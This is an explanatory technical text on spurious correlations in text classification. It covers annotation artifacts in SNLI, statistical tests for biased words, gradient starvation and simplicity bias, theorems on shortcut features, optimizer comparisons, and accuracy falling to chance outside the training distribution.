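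All three processes can produce the same counts, but the correlations change under different conditions. A confounded correlation changes with the mix of sources, for example if books are rare in the training data and common later. A correlation due to selection changes with the selection rule, for example if a classifier trained on frequently reviewed films is applied to all films. If writers produced the texts to fit assigned labels, the correlation may change when writers get different instructions.

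### Sentences written to fit a label

The best-known example of labels influencing word choice is in SNLI. Its developers showed crowdworkers a photo caption, which served as the premise, and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. The workers therefore knew each sentence's label before writing it.

Gururangan and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. They trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis, not the premise, and it labelled 67% of the SNLI test examples correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI the classifier scored 52–54%, against about 35% for the most common label.

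A few of the workers' habits explain many of the clues. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added details the caption left open, often a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they negated the caption or described something incompatible with it. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because so many photos show dogs.

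*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an example in which negation turns a caption about a boy in a large pool into "Nobody is in a pool". In SNLI, the phrases "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only in contradictions.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They gave "Two dogs are running through a field" as a sample premise and "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group with different instructions.

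Text written by language models has similar patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. BERT classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses were 86–96% accurate, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. The models' wording was very repetitive, with "swimming in a pool" occurring more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples from GPT-4. Two of the strongest signs of a neutral label in Llama 2's hypotheses, "someone" and "catch", also appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, which supports the priming explanation at least for models. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, so a developer who filtered it could get better data from the same models.

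Artifacts also made NLI models look better than they were. Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models of the time that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The best scored 93% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 73% on the rest. Some of this gap may arise because the remaining examples are harder in other ways.

### From a biased choice to a biased count

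Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how much such a habit shifts the counts. They start from a competency problem with labels 0 and 1, so half the texts containing a given word have label 1 and half label 0. An annotator draws a text at random. If it contains the word and has label 0, the annotator discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Otherwise, the annotator adds the text to the dataset.

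Let *f* be the share of texts in the population that contain the word. On a single draw,

P(word, label 1, kept) = f/2

P(word, label 0, kept) = (f/2) · (1 − r)

After discarding a text, the annotator draws again under the same rules. These repeated draws multiply both probabilities by the same factor, 1/(1 − fr/2), which cancels out in the share of texts with label 1:

P(y = 1 | word) = (f/2) / [ f/2 + (f/2) · (1 − r) ] = 1 / (2 − r)

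For example, take 200 texts that contain the word, 100 with each label, and let *r* be 0.5. The annotator keeps all 100 texts with label 1 and discards about half of those with label 0, leaving about 50. The share with label 1 is then 100/150, or 0.667. It would be 0.5 if the annotator discarded nothing, and 1 if the annotator discarded every text with label 0. A share of 92%, the figure for "Spielberg" in SST-2, corresponds to an *r* of about 0.91.

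Gardner and colleagues do not suggest that people write or collect texts this way. The model describes selection, but a crowdworker who thinks of "nobody" whenever she needs a contradiction produces similar counts. Eisenstein objects that they attribute correlations too narrowly to annotators' biases and priming, since reviewers who like pizza also make "pizza" more common in positive reviews. It is therefore safer to treat *r* as a measure of the imbalance, whatever its cause.

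### Why more data does not help

To test whether a word's imbalance could be due to chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the observed share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p₀* is the share expected without bias, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. The denominator is the typical deviation of *p̂* from *p₀* by chance, so *z* is the number of such deviations between *p̂* and *p₀*.

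The next table applies the test to a word with *r* = 0.5, assuming an observed share of exactly 0.667. The last column shows how much that share would vary between datasets of the same size.

| Occurrences of the word | z | Range containing about 95% of observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

An unbiased word would reach a *z* of 1.8 about 3% of the time, but 3.3 only about once in 2,300 cases. The ranges come from the standard binomial variance, (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n). (Gardner and colleagues print this formula with an extra square, apparently by mistake.) As *n* grows, the observed share approaches 0.667 rather than 0.5, so more data from the same process makes the artifact more certain without removing it.

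Ravuru and Srivastava write that biased annotation makes spurious correlations "more pronounced" as datasets grow. In this model the correlation stays the same strength, but more words occur often enough for a test to detect their bias.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, with *p₀* = 1/3 because there are three labels. At an ordinary 1% significance level for each word, about 280 unbiased words would have failed by chance, so they divided the level by the number of words, which raises the required *z* to about 5. A great many words still exceeded it. Far fewer did in a random sample of 24% of the data, as expected if sample size limits detection.

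Hiring more annotators helps if their biases differ, because differing biases tend to cancel out. It does not help with habits they all share, including any they pick up from the instructions.

### Strength and certainty

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by a different measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) ] = log₂ [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

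When the labels are equally common, the denominator on the right is the same for every word and label, so the ranking depends only on the share of a word's occurrences that have the label. The two measures can rank the same words in opposite orders. The counts for "Nobody" and "sleeping" below come from Proebsting and Poliak's sample of SNLI, and the first row shows a made-up word that occurs once.

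| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a word that occurs once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| "Nobody" | 592 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 30.8 |
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 44.9 |

PMI ranks the word that occurs only once highest, although a single occurrence is almost no evidence of bias. The *z*-test ranks "sleeping" highest because it is both common and skewed toward one label. Chen (2024), in *No More Distractions*, found the same on the full SNLI training set, where "nobody" appears with the contradiction label 99% of the time, but "sleeping" has the highest *z*, about 80, among words that occur 1,000 to 10,000 times.

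Researchers who use PMI usually correct for its problem with rare words. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. For the one-off word, this changes the counts under the three labels from 1, 0 and 0 to 101, 100 and 100, so its PMI falls almost to zero. The correction works, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary. The *z*-test takes frequency into account without such a constant. But in a large dataset, even a trivial imbalance in a very common word gets a high *z*. PMI is therefore better for measuring how strong a correlation is, and *z* is better for measuring how certain it is.

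### Correlation by chance

A word can also correlate with a label by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "definitely", which might happen to occur more often in a dataset's positive reviews. This is unlikely for any particular word, but a large vocabulary will contain some such words.

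They estimate how many. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that *V* words are uninformative, each occurring in a text with probability at most *p* whatever the label. A word counts as spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies under label 1 and label 0 exceeds a threshold *γ*. In a dataset of *D* texts, the expected number of spurious words is at least

V · [ 1 − Φ(γ/σ) ], where σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1)

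Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If a dataset has 10,000 texts and each of 10,000 uninformative words occurs in one text in a thousand, a typical word occurs in about ten texts. If a word counts as spurious when it is more than twice as frequent under label 1, the formula gives at least 140 spurious words.

This bound is loose. With equally common labels, the variance in the proof is four times *σ²*, and using it raises the estimate to about 1,360. With 100,000 texts, the same calculation gives only about 3. More data therefore removes chance correlations, but not those that come from a biased process. But a larger collection usually also contains new rare words, so some chance correlations are likely to remain.

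Kuleshov and colleagues use these correlations to explain why replacing words with near-synonyms, such as "certainly" with "definitely", can change a classifier's label. In Yelp reviews of businesses, replacing about a tenth of the words cut one neural network's accuracy from 95% to 33%. They acknowledge that near-synonyms can also have different associations for real reasons, such as a second meaning, so this result does not establish that the correlations arose by chance.

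### Predicting the label from stop words

Words that nobody would choose as clues to a label can also correlate with it. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) studied stop words, very common words with little content, such as "and", "of" and "the". They deleted all other words from each text, shuffled the stop words, and fine-tuned BERT on these shuffled texts. Both labels were equally common in every dataset, so guessing would score 50%.

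| Dataset | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Twitter (emotions in tweets) | 98.4% | 57.8% |

The stop words alone predicted labels better than guessing on every dataset. On BoolQ, BERT was almost as accurate with only the stop words as with the full text. A simple formula based only on how often each stop word occurs under each label scored 70% on Yelp and 64% on IMDb, so the result does not depend on BERT.

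Liusie and colleagues attribute all of the accuracy above 50% to spurious features, which goes a little too far. Their list of stop words includes "not" and "no", which can be real evidence about a review even when its words are out of order. Some of the accuracy may also come from the length of the text, since longer texts have more stop words. Liusie and colleagues do not identify which process produced the imbalance, but a hidden common cause, such as the writer's style, seems more likely than a deliberate choice of words.

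The correlations seem specific to their source. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDb reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words, it scored 57.7% on IMDb, 53.7% on Rotten Tomatoes and exactly 50% on tweets.

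## Why training favours the spurious word

Ordinary training tends to make a classifier rely on spurious correlations because it strengthens whatever currently predicts the label, relevant or not. The effect appears in the first two steps of training a classifier with one weight per word.

### Two steps of training

Suppose a classifier has only two features, a spurious cue and a genuine word. Each is +1 if it points to "positive" and −1 if it points to "negative", and the label *y* uses the same two values. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training texts and the genuine word in 80%, since even "excellent" sometimes appears in negative reviews.

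Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. With the negative-logarithm loss, also called the logistic loss, one step changes the weight of feature *j* by

Δθⱼ = η · E[ q · y · xⱼ ]

E is the average over the training texts, the learning rate η sets the step size, and *q* is the probability that the classifier currently gives the wrong label. All weights start at zero, so *q* is one half for every text, and the first step increases each weight by η/2 times E[y·xⱼ]. E[y·xⱼ] is the share of texts in which the feature agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the cue and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the genuine word. With a learning rate of 1, the weights after one step are 0.45 for the cue and 0.30 for the genuine word.

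If the two features err independently, the texts now fall into four groups.

| Features pointing to the right label | Share of texts | Sum in favour of the right label | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 76% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| cue only | 19% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| genuine word only | 4% | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| neither | 1% | −0.75 | 0.68 |

In the largest group, *q* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.32, so those texts contribute about a third less to the next step. The second step adds 0.30 to the cue's weight and 0.17 to the genuine word's, which would have gained 0.23 without the cue in the data. The genuine word gains about a quarter less because the classifier is already fairly confident about texts that the cue helps it get right.

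*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In one experiment, the dog pictures in the training set were brighter than the cat pictures, and the network learned to classify by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network trained with a penalty on large weights, that when two features share training examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the other. The paper also points out that this can be useful, since ignoring weak features prevents some overfitting.

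In the two-feature example, starvation only delays learning of the genuine word. With enough training and no penalty, the weights settle at 2.94 for the cue and 1.39 for the genuine word. The genuine word would get the same weight if the cue were absent. The classifier still follows the cue whenever the two disagree. This is the best policy on the training distribution because the cue is right in 83% of those disagreements.

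How quickly a feature gains influence also depends on how strongly it registers in the model's input. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious feature to be learned first:

βₛ · (2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and genuine features, and α is the share of examples in the majority group. The factor 2α − 1 is agreement minus disagreement, as in the two-feature example. At α = 0.92 it is 0.84, so a genuine feature less than 84% as strong as the spurious one is learned more slowly. Under this condition, they prove that early in training the expected loss is below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss of a coin-flip guess) for majority examples and above it for minority examples. Their proof uses a linear approximation of a network, and their experiments use images.

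Most real words are absent from most texts. If an absent word has the value 0 instead of −1, only the texts that contain it contribute to its gradient. If a name occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and 92% of those sentences are positive, its gradient starts at 0.00084 instead of 0.84. Common cues therefore have a large advantage over rare ones, and a rare name may need many passes through the data to gain a large weight.

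### When the genuine feature is perfect

In the two-feature example, the cue was better evidence than the genuine feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can still rely on the cue when the genuine feature always gives the right answer, even though it could then reach zero loss without the cue.

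In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples, each with 300 input numbers. One number was the label itself, coded ±1. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier got every training example right, but on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

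Many solutions classify the training data perfectly, and the one that gradient descent finds explains why the model relies on the shortcut. An example's margin is the classifier's score in favour of the right label. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The genuine feature alone needs a weight of 1 to do this. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, because its values are ten times as large, but it misclassifies about 100 training examples. The classifier can correct those by adding small weights on the noise, which in effect memorises them. Puli and colleagues prove that this combination has a smaller sum of squared weights than relying mainly on the genuine feature if the shortcut is large enough, the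 minority small enough and the noise inputs numerous enough.

The memorised corrections do not help with new texts. In the experiment, test accuracy was about 90% on texts where the shortcut gave the correct label and about 30% where it gave the wrong one.

Max-margin solutions cannot fully explain why models learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks trained with squared error learn them too. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their target, so it does not reward ever larger margins. The paper attributes the bias towards shortcuts to learning the labels themselves.

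### Combinations of words

A genuine feature is at a greater disadvantage if it is a combination of words. In the four reviews that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "amazing" or "disappointing", E[y·xⱼ] is zero for every word, as the competency assumption requires, so no word has an initial gradient, whereas a spurious cue such as a director's name has one from the start.

In this pattern, called exclusive or (XOR), the label depends on whether two features match, and neither feature alone helps predict it. Real negation resembles XOR only roughly, since words such as "good" do correlate with praise. A classifier that adds up word weights cannot learn a pure XOR pattern, but a neural network can, because its hidden units (which compute values between input and output) can respond to combinations of features. These units start with random weights and barely respond to the right combination,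 so learning is slow at first.

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then differences in how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. A single-token cue is a difference in averages, whereas in XOR the class averages are identical and only the relation between the two inputs differs. The paper also cites findings that language models' predictions track the frequencies of single words very early in training. It raises another possibility, that networks merely prefer patterns that are frequent in their data, and that most data happen to be rich in simple ones.

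### A theorem about XOR and a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how a single cue can suppress an XOR pattern. Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The first two determine the label and the third is the cue:

y = −x₁ · x₂

P(x₃ = y) = 1 − λ

The remaining numbers are random. Suppose x₁ = +1 means the adjective is negated and x₂ = +1 means it is favourable. Then "not good" gets the label −1 and "not bad" gets +1. The share of minority examples, in which the cue is wrong, is λ.

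The network has one layer of *p* hidden units:

f(x) = (1/p) · [ a₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₚ · max(0, wₚ·x) ]

Each unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight *a*. The predicted label is the sign of the network's output *f*. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so there is no fixed training set for the network to memorise.

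LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. In the table, ε is the size of the initial weights, and the phase lengths omit constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d) / (η√d) | In each unit, the sign of the cue's weight comes to match the sign of the output weight. |
| Ib | log log d / η | The cue's weight grows exponentially, until the network's prediction for a typical input depends on the cue alone. |
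| II | [ log d / log log d + log(1/ε) ] / η | The cue's weight grows more slowly, and learning of the XOR pattern almost stops. |

Phase Ia matters because a unit with a positive output weight is useful only if it responds to cues that point to "positive". Once the signs match, the cue's weight and the XOR weights both grow by a roughly constant percentage per step. The cue's weight also gets a fixed addition at every step that is larger by a factor of about √d, so it gets far ahead of the XOR weights early on. In Phase II, the network is confident about the majority examples, so they contribute little gradient. The network could still learn the XOR pattern from the minority examples, but there are very few of them.

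As *d* grows, accuracy at the end of Phase II tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. With probability approaching 1, both accuracies are within d⁻ᶜ of these limits, for a constant *C*. Without the cue, roughly the same number of examples would have been enough to learn XOR.

The theorem requires the minority's share, λ, to shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so it does not cover a fixed minority of 8%, as for "Spielberg" in SST-2. It also describes the network at a particular point in training and does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

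### What changes with a fixed minority

For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation rather than a full proof. In this case, the cue's weight stops growing when the network gives the cue's label a probability of 1 − λ, which is how often the cue is right. The network is then confidently wrong about the minority examples, which together contribute as much gradient for the XOR pattern as the whole majority does.

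Their calculation follows one representative unit and gives the time at which its XOR weight overtakes its cue weight:

τ = log( √γ / s₀ ) / [ 2λ(1 − λ)γ ], where γ = log( (1 − λ)/λ )

Here s₀ is the initial XOR weight, and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With the simulations' values of s₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 400 steps for a minority of 8%, 1,700 for 1% and 11,400 for 0.1%. The count starts once the cue's weight has settled, and the formula ignores interactions between units. The results roughly agree with the simulations, where some units picked up the XOR pattern around step 500 when λ was large enough.

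Even then, some hidden units kept responding to the cue while others specialised in the XOR pattern. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already observed this division with a wider range of artificial patterns. They also found that networks learn the genuine pattern later when the cue is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and that even a cue almost as complex as the genuine pattern causes some delay. With a continuous supply of new examples, their networks eventually learned the genuine pattern perfectly, even when the cue matched the label 99% of the time.

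Fine-tuning data is usually limited. Qiu and colleagues found that on datasets of limited size, models that learned the genuine pattern more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. If a developer stops training when average accuracy levels off, the network may still depend on the spurious cue.

### How much data the genuine pattern needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from the shortcut to the genuine pattern by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of *N* texts that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its errors. The total length in bits is

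total cost = L(rule) + N · (average bits per label, given the rule)

A simple rule takes little space to describe but may need many corrections. Marty and colleagues propose that a network learns roughly the rule with the shortest combined description and corrections.

For example, suppose that a cue-based rule takes 100 bits to describe and the genuine rule takes 2,000. The genuine rule is always right, while the cue is right 92% of the time, which leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty per label. For *N* texts, the genuine rule gives a shorter total description of the labels when 0.40 · *N* exceeds the 1,900-bit difference between the rules, at about 4,700 texts. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this takes about 23,500 texts. If the cue is always right, the cue-based rule gives the shorter description for any number of texts.

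More data from the same source does not remove an artifact, but it adds exceptions to the correlation, and these can make the genuine rule worth learning. In the example, the two switching points correspond to about 380 and 235 exceptions. The number of exceptions differs much less between these points than the size of the dataset does, so by this account their number matters more than their percentage.

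To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one version, the digit's shape determined the label and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. They could not calculate the length of a rule directly, so they estimated it from how many examples a network needed to learn that rule alone. As predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had many. When colour was less reliable, they switched with fewer examples. Across many settings, including those of a second version, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

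The second version shows that more data can also make networks rely more on a spurious rule. Here shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, and colour alone did not predict it at all. But each picture also carried one of 100 small watermark patterns, which determined which of two colour codes applied. A network that memorised the patterns could therefore predict the label from the watermark and colour together. With a moderate amount of data, simplicity bias kept the networks from learning this complicated rule, and they relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the watermark rule, which would fail in any new collection with different patterns.

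The theory has not yet been tested on text. It also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas the real networks shifted gradually between rules and used a mixture near the switching point. As Marty and colleagues point out, the theory plausibly implies that pretraining may make the genuine rule easier to learn by teaching the model much of it in advance.

### The choice of optimizer

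Plain SGD is one optimizer, a method for turning gradients into weight changes. The most common alternative is Adam, which scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that every direction in the matrix changes at about the same rate. Models trained with an optimizer that has less simplicity bias might also rely less on shortcuts.

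Some results suggest that the choice of optimiser affects how much a network relies on a spurious feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes networks trained to tell pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of 1 and 2. A coloured patch in the corner of each picture always matched the label during training. When the patch colours were swapped at test time, the network trained with Adam scored 86% and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6%.

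Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that whether SGD or Muon copes better with a spurious cue depends on how strong the cue is. They added a single pixel to pictures of digits, in a position that gave away the label, and measured how well the networks classified digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the dominant feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Muon learns both at once, so it picks up a faint pixel sooner but is more likely to learn the digit even when the pixel is bright.

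Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, also found no fixed ranking. In one of their artificial tasks, the label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single strong cue matched the label 90% of the time. In another, the label depended on the XOR of two signals, and a cue matched it about 65% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test examples where the cue was wrong.

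| Task | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 signals, 90% cue | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| XOR pairs, 65% cue | 82% | 72% | 83% |

Muon was the most dependent on the cue in the first task and the least in the second. The tasks differ in several ways, including the strength of the cue, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. When Zhang and Liu removed the cue from the first task during training, all three methods reached about 80%. The networks could learn from the 17 signals but largely failed to use them when the cue was present. All of these experiments use images or artificial inputs, so they offer little guidance on which optimizer to use for fine-tuning a text classifier.

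### Which of two text features a classifier adopts

A pretrained language model already represents many complex properties of a text before fine-tuning begins, so what counts as "simple" for it is not just a matter of being a single word. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model's internal vectors and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. This would explain why a model may represent grammar well and still classify by a cruder clue that is easier to extract.

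Experiments from 2026 measured this competition for 37 features of text, from the language of a passage to the presence of one planted word. The researchers paired the features so that both predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class might consist of Spanish passages with computer code and the other of English passages without it. They then tested the classifier on English passages with code and Spanish passages without it to see which feature it had learned to use, which in this case was language.

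They found that a single number per feature, its "feature strength", predicts most of these contests:

average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The log-odds measure how confidently the classifier sides with one feature when two features conflict. Each feature has a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will follow, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers estimated the strengths without a given pair, then predicted that pair's winner, and were right for 92% of pairs. The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, both of which are visible throughout a text. Whether a passage contained false statements was among the weakest.

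The researchers also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that take a fixed model's internal vectors as input. Feature strength predicted the winner for 96% of pairs with probes, but the strengths differed from those in fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. For probes that use the average vector of a passage, strength depended almost entirely on how far the feature shifted that average. Fine-tuned models relied on some features much more than this shift would suggest, especially planted words and phrases. A single word hardly changes the average of a long passage, but fine-tuning can teach a model to detect it. The researchers suspected that this explained the difference but could not confirm it.

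Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuning towards that feature but barely changed the averaged probe. A probe therefore does not reliably predict which feature a fine-tuned model will adopt.

These results are less certain than the formula suggests. Language models wrote most of the passages, AI tools did much of the experimental work, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong. The rankings mostly held for four other models. But when two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

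In real datasets the correlation is rarely perfect, so the researchers also added counterexamples in which only the weaker feature gave the right label. The number of counterexamples mattered for both probes and fine-tuned models, rather than their share of the data. The compression account predicts much the same result, although the researchers didn't design this experiment to test it.

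## Why accuracy falls to chance outside the training distribution

A classifier that has learned to rely on a spurious token keeps relying on it after the token stops predicting the label. Its accuracy then depends on how often the token still matches the correct label, so it is often no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

### Predictions that are independent of the label

Suppose a classifier bases its predictions only on a spurious cue, and the cue is independent of the correct label in the new data. Its predictions are then independent of the label too. The probability that a text has label *k* and that the classifier also predicts *k* is the product of the two separate probabilities, so accuracy is the sum of these products over all *K* labels:

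accuracy = Σ P(prediction = k) · P(label = k)

If the K labels are equally common, every P(label = k) is 1/K. The prediction probabilities add up to 1, so accuracy is 1/K, whichever labels the classifier predicts most often. With two labels, a classifier that labels every review positive and one that picks labels at random with equal probability both score 50%.

NLI has three labels, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 67% on SNLI, but it would fall to chance on a dataset where their wording gave no information about the labels.

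Chance accuracy is higher when one label is much more common than the others, so a high score on such data may mean very little. About 8% of the comments in the Civil Comments data are toxic. A classifier that labels a random 8% of comments toxic is right on 0.08² + 0.92², or 85% of them, and one that never predicts "toxic" is right on 92%.

Accuracy can also fall below chance. With two labels, a classifier that always follows the cue gets the whole majority group right and the whole minority group wrong, an extreme that LaBonte and Muthukumar approach in their theorem about XOR patterns. Its accuracy is therefore the majority group's share of the test data. If the cue matches the label in 95% of the training texts, 50% of a second collection and 5% of a third, the classifier scores 95%, 50% and 5% on them.

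In experiments with images, accuracy has fallen both to chance and below it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) includes a task in which a classifier can use either shape or texture. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 95% on the training data and 50% on the test data, while one trained without the spurious correlation scored 86% on both. In a second task, which used coloured digits, reversing the colour cue at test time reduced accuracy from 85% to 10%.

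Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they inserted cue words into texts. The cues indicated the correct label 80% of the time on average in training and always indicated the wrong one in the test. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% for a classifier that judged whether book reviews were helpful, and from 81.2% to 14.7% for one that told thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. A classifier that used only the cue would have fallen from 80% to zero, so these two relied on it for most texts. The researchers kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a final linear layer, so full fine-tuning might give different figures.

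### One genuine word and one spurious word

In the earlier example of a genuine word that is right in 80% of the training texts and a spurious one that is right in 95%, the best policy on the training data is to follow the spurious word. Comparing the strength of their evidence shows when this changes. If the labels are equally common and a word is right with probability *p*, the log-odds in favour of the label it points to are

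log( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds are 1.39 for the genuine word and 2.94 for the spurious one. Because the two words' errors are independent, their log-odds add when the words indicate the same label and subtract when they indicate different labels.

The genuine word therefore affects the best classifier's confidence but never its decision. The next table compares this case with one in which the spurious word matches the label only 75% of the time.

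| Spurious word right in training | Its log-odds | Word the best classifier follows | Training accuracy | Accuracy once the spurious word is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | spurious | 95% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.10 | genuine | 80% | 80% |

The classifier switches to the spurious word once that word is more reliable than the genuine one, which is right 80% of the time. The trade-off is especially poor just above that point. Relying on a spurious word that is right 81% of the time raises training accuracy by one percentage point but lowers accuracy outside the training distribution by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. More data from the same source would not help, because the classifier is already the best one for that source.

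The classifier's errors are systematic, not random, even though its accuracy is 50%. Once the spurious word is uninformative, it indicates the same label as the genuine word in half the texts, and the classifier is right on 80% of those. In the other half the two words indicate different labels, and the classifier is right on only 20%, which brings its overall accuracy to chance.

The classifier's scores also contain some information from the genuine word. We can measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank texts no better than chance. In this example the AUC is 0.65, even though accuracy is 50%.

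Real networks can do worse than the best classifier in the two-word example, which adds up all the evidence. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial and image data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers randomised only the simplest feature, the AUC fell to 0.5, which is chance level, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the others. This happened even with 249 complex features and a single simple one.

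### "Book", "movie" and "people"

Chew and colleagues made the accuracy of a standard fine-tuned language model fall to chance. They sampled 50,000 training and 50,000 test examples from each of two collections of real texts. One contained positive and negative Amazon product reviews. The other, which they call Jigsaw, contained comments from the Civil Comments data. They balanced the comments so that half were toxic, which makes chance 50%.

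They then created spurious tokens by deleting texts. They removed every negative review containing "book", every positive review containing "movie", and every non-toxic comment containing "people". Each word then occurred with only one label. The remaining texts were still natural because they did not insert or rewrite anything.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered data. They then measured its "biased accuracy" on test data filtered in the same way and its "robust accuracy" on unfiltered test examples that contain at least one of the spurious tokens. For comparison, they trained a second RoBERTa on an unfiltered sample of the same size. All figures are averages over three training runs.

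| Training data | Reviews, biased accuracy | Reviews, robust accuracy | Comments, biased accuracy | Comments, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Unfiltered | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

On the filtered test data, the model with the shortcut was about one percentage point better than the model without it. On unfiltered texts containing a spurious token, it was 42 points worse for reviews and 32 points worse for comments.

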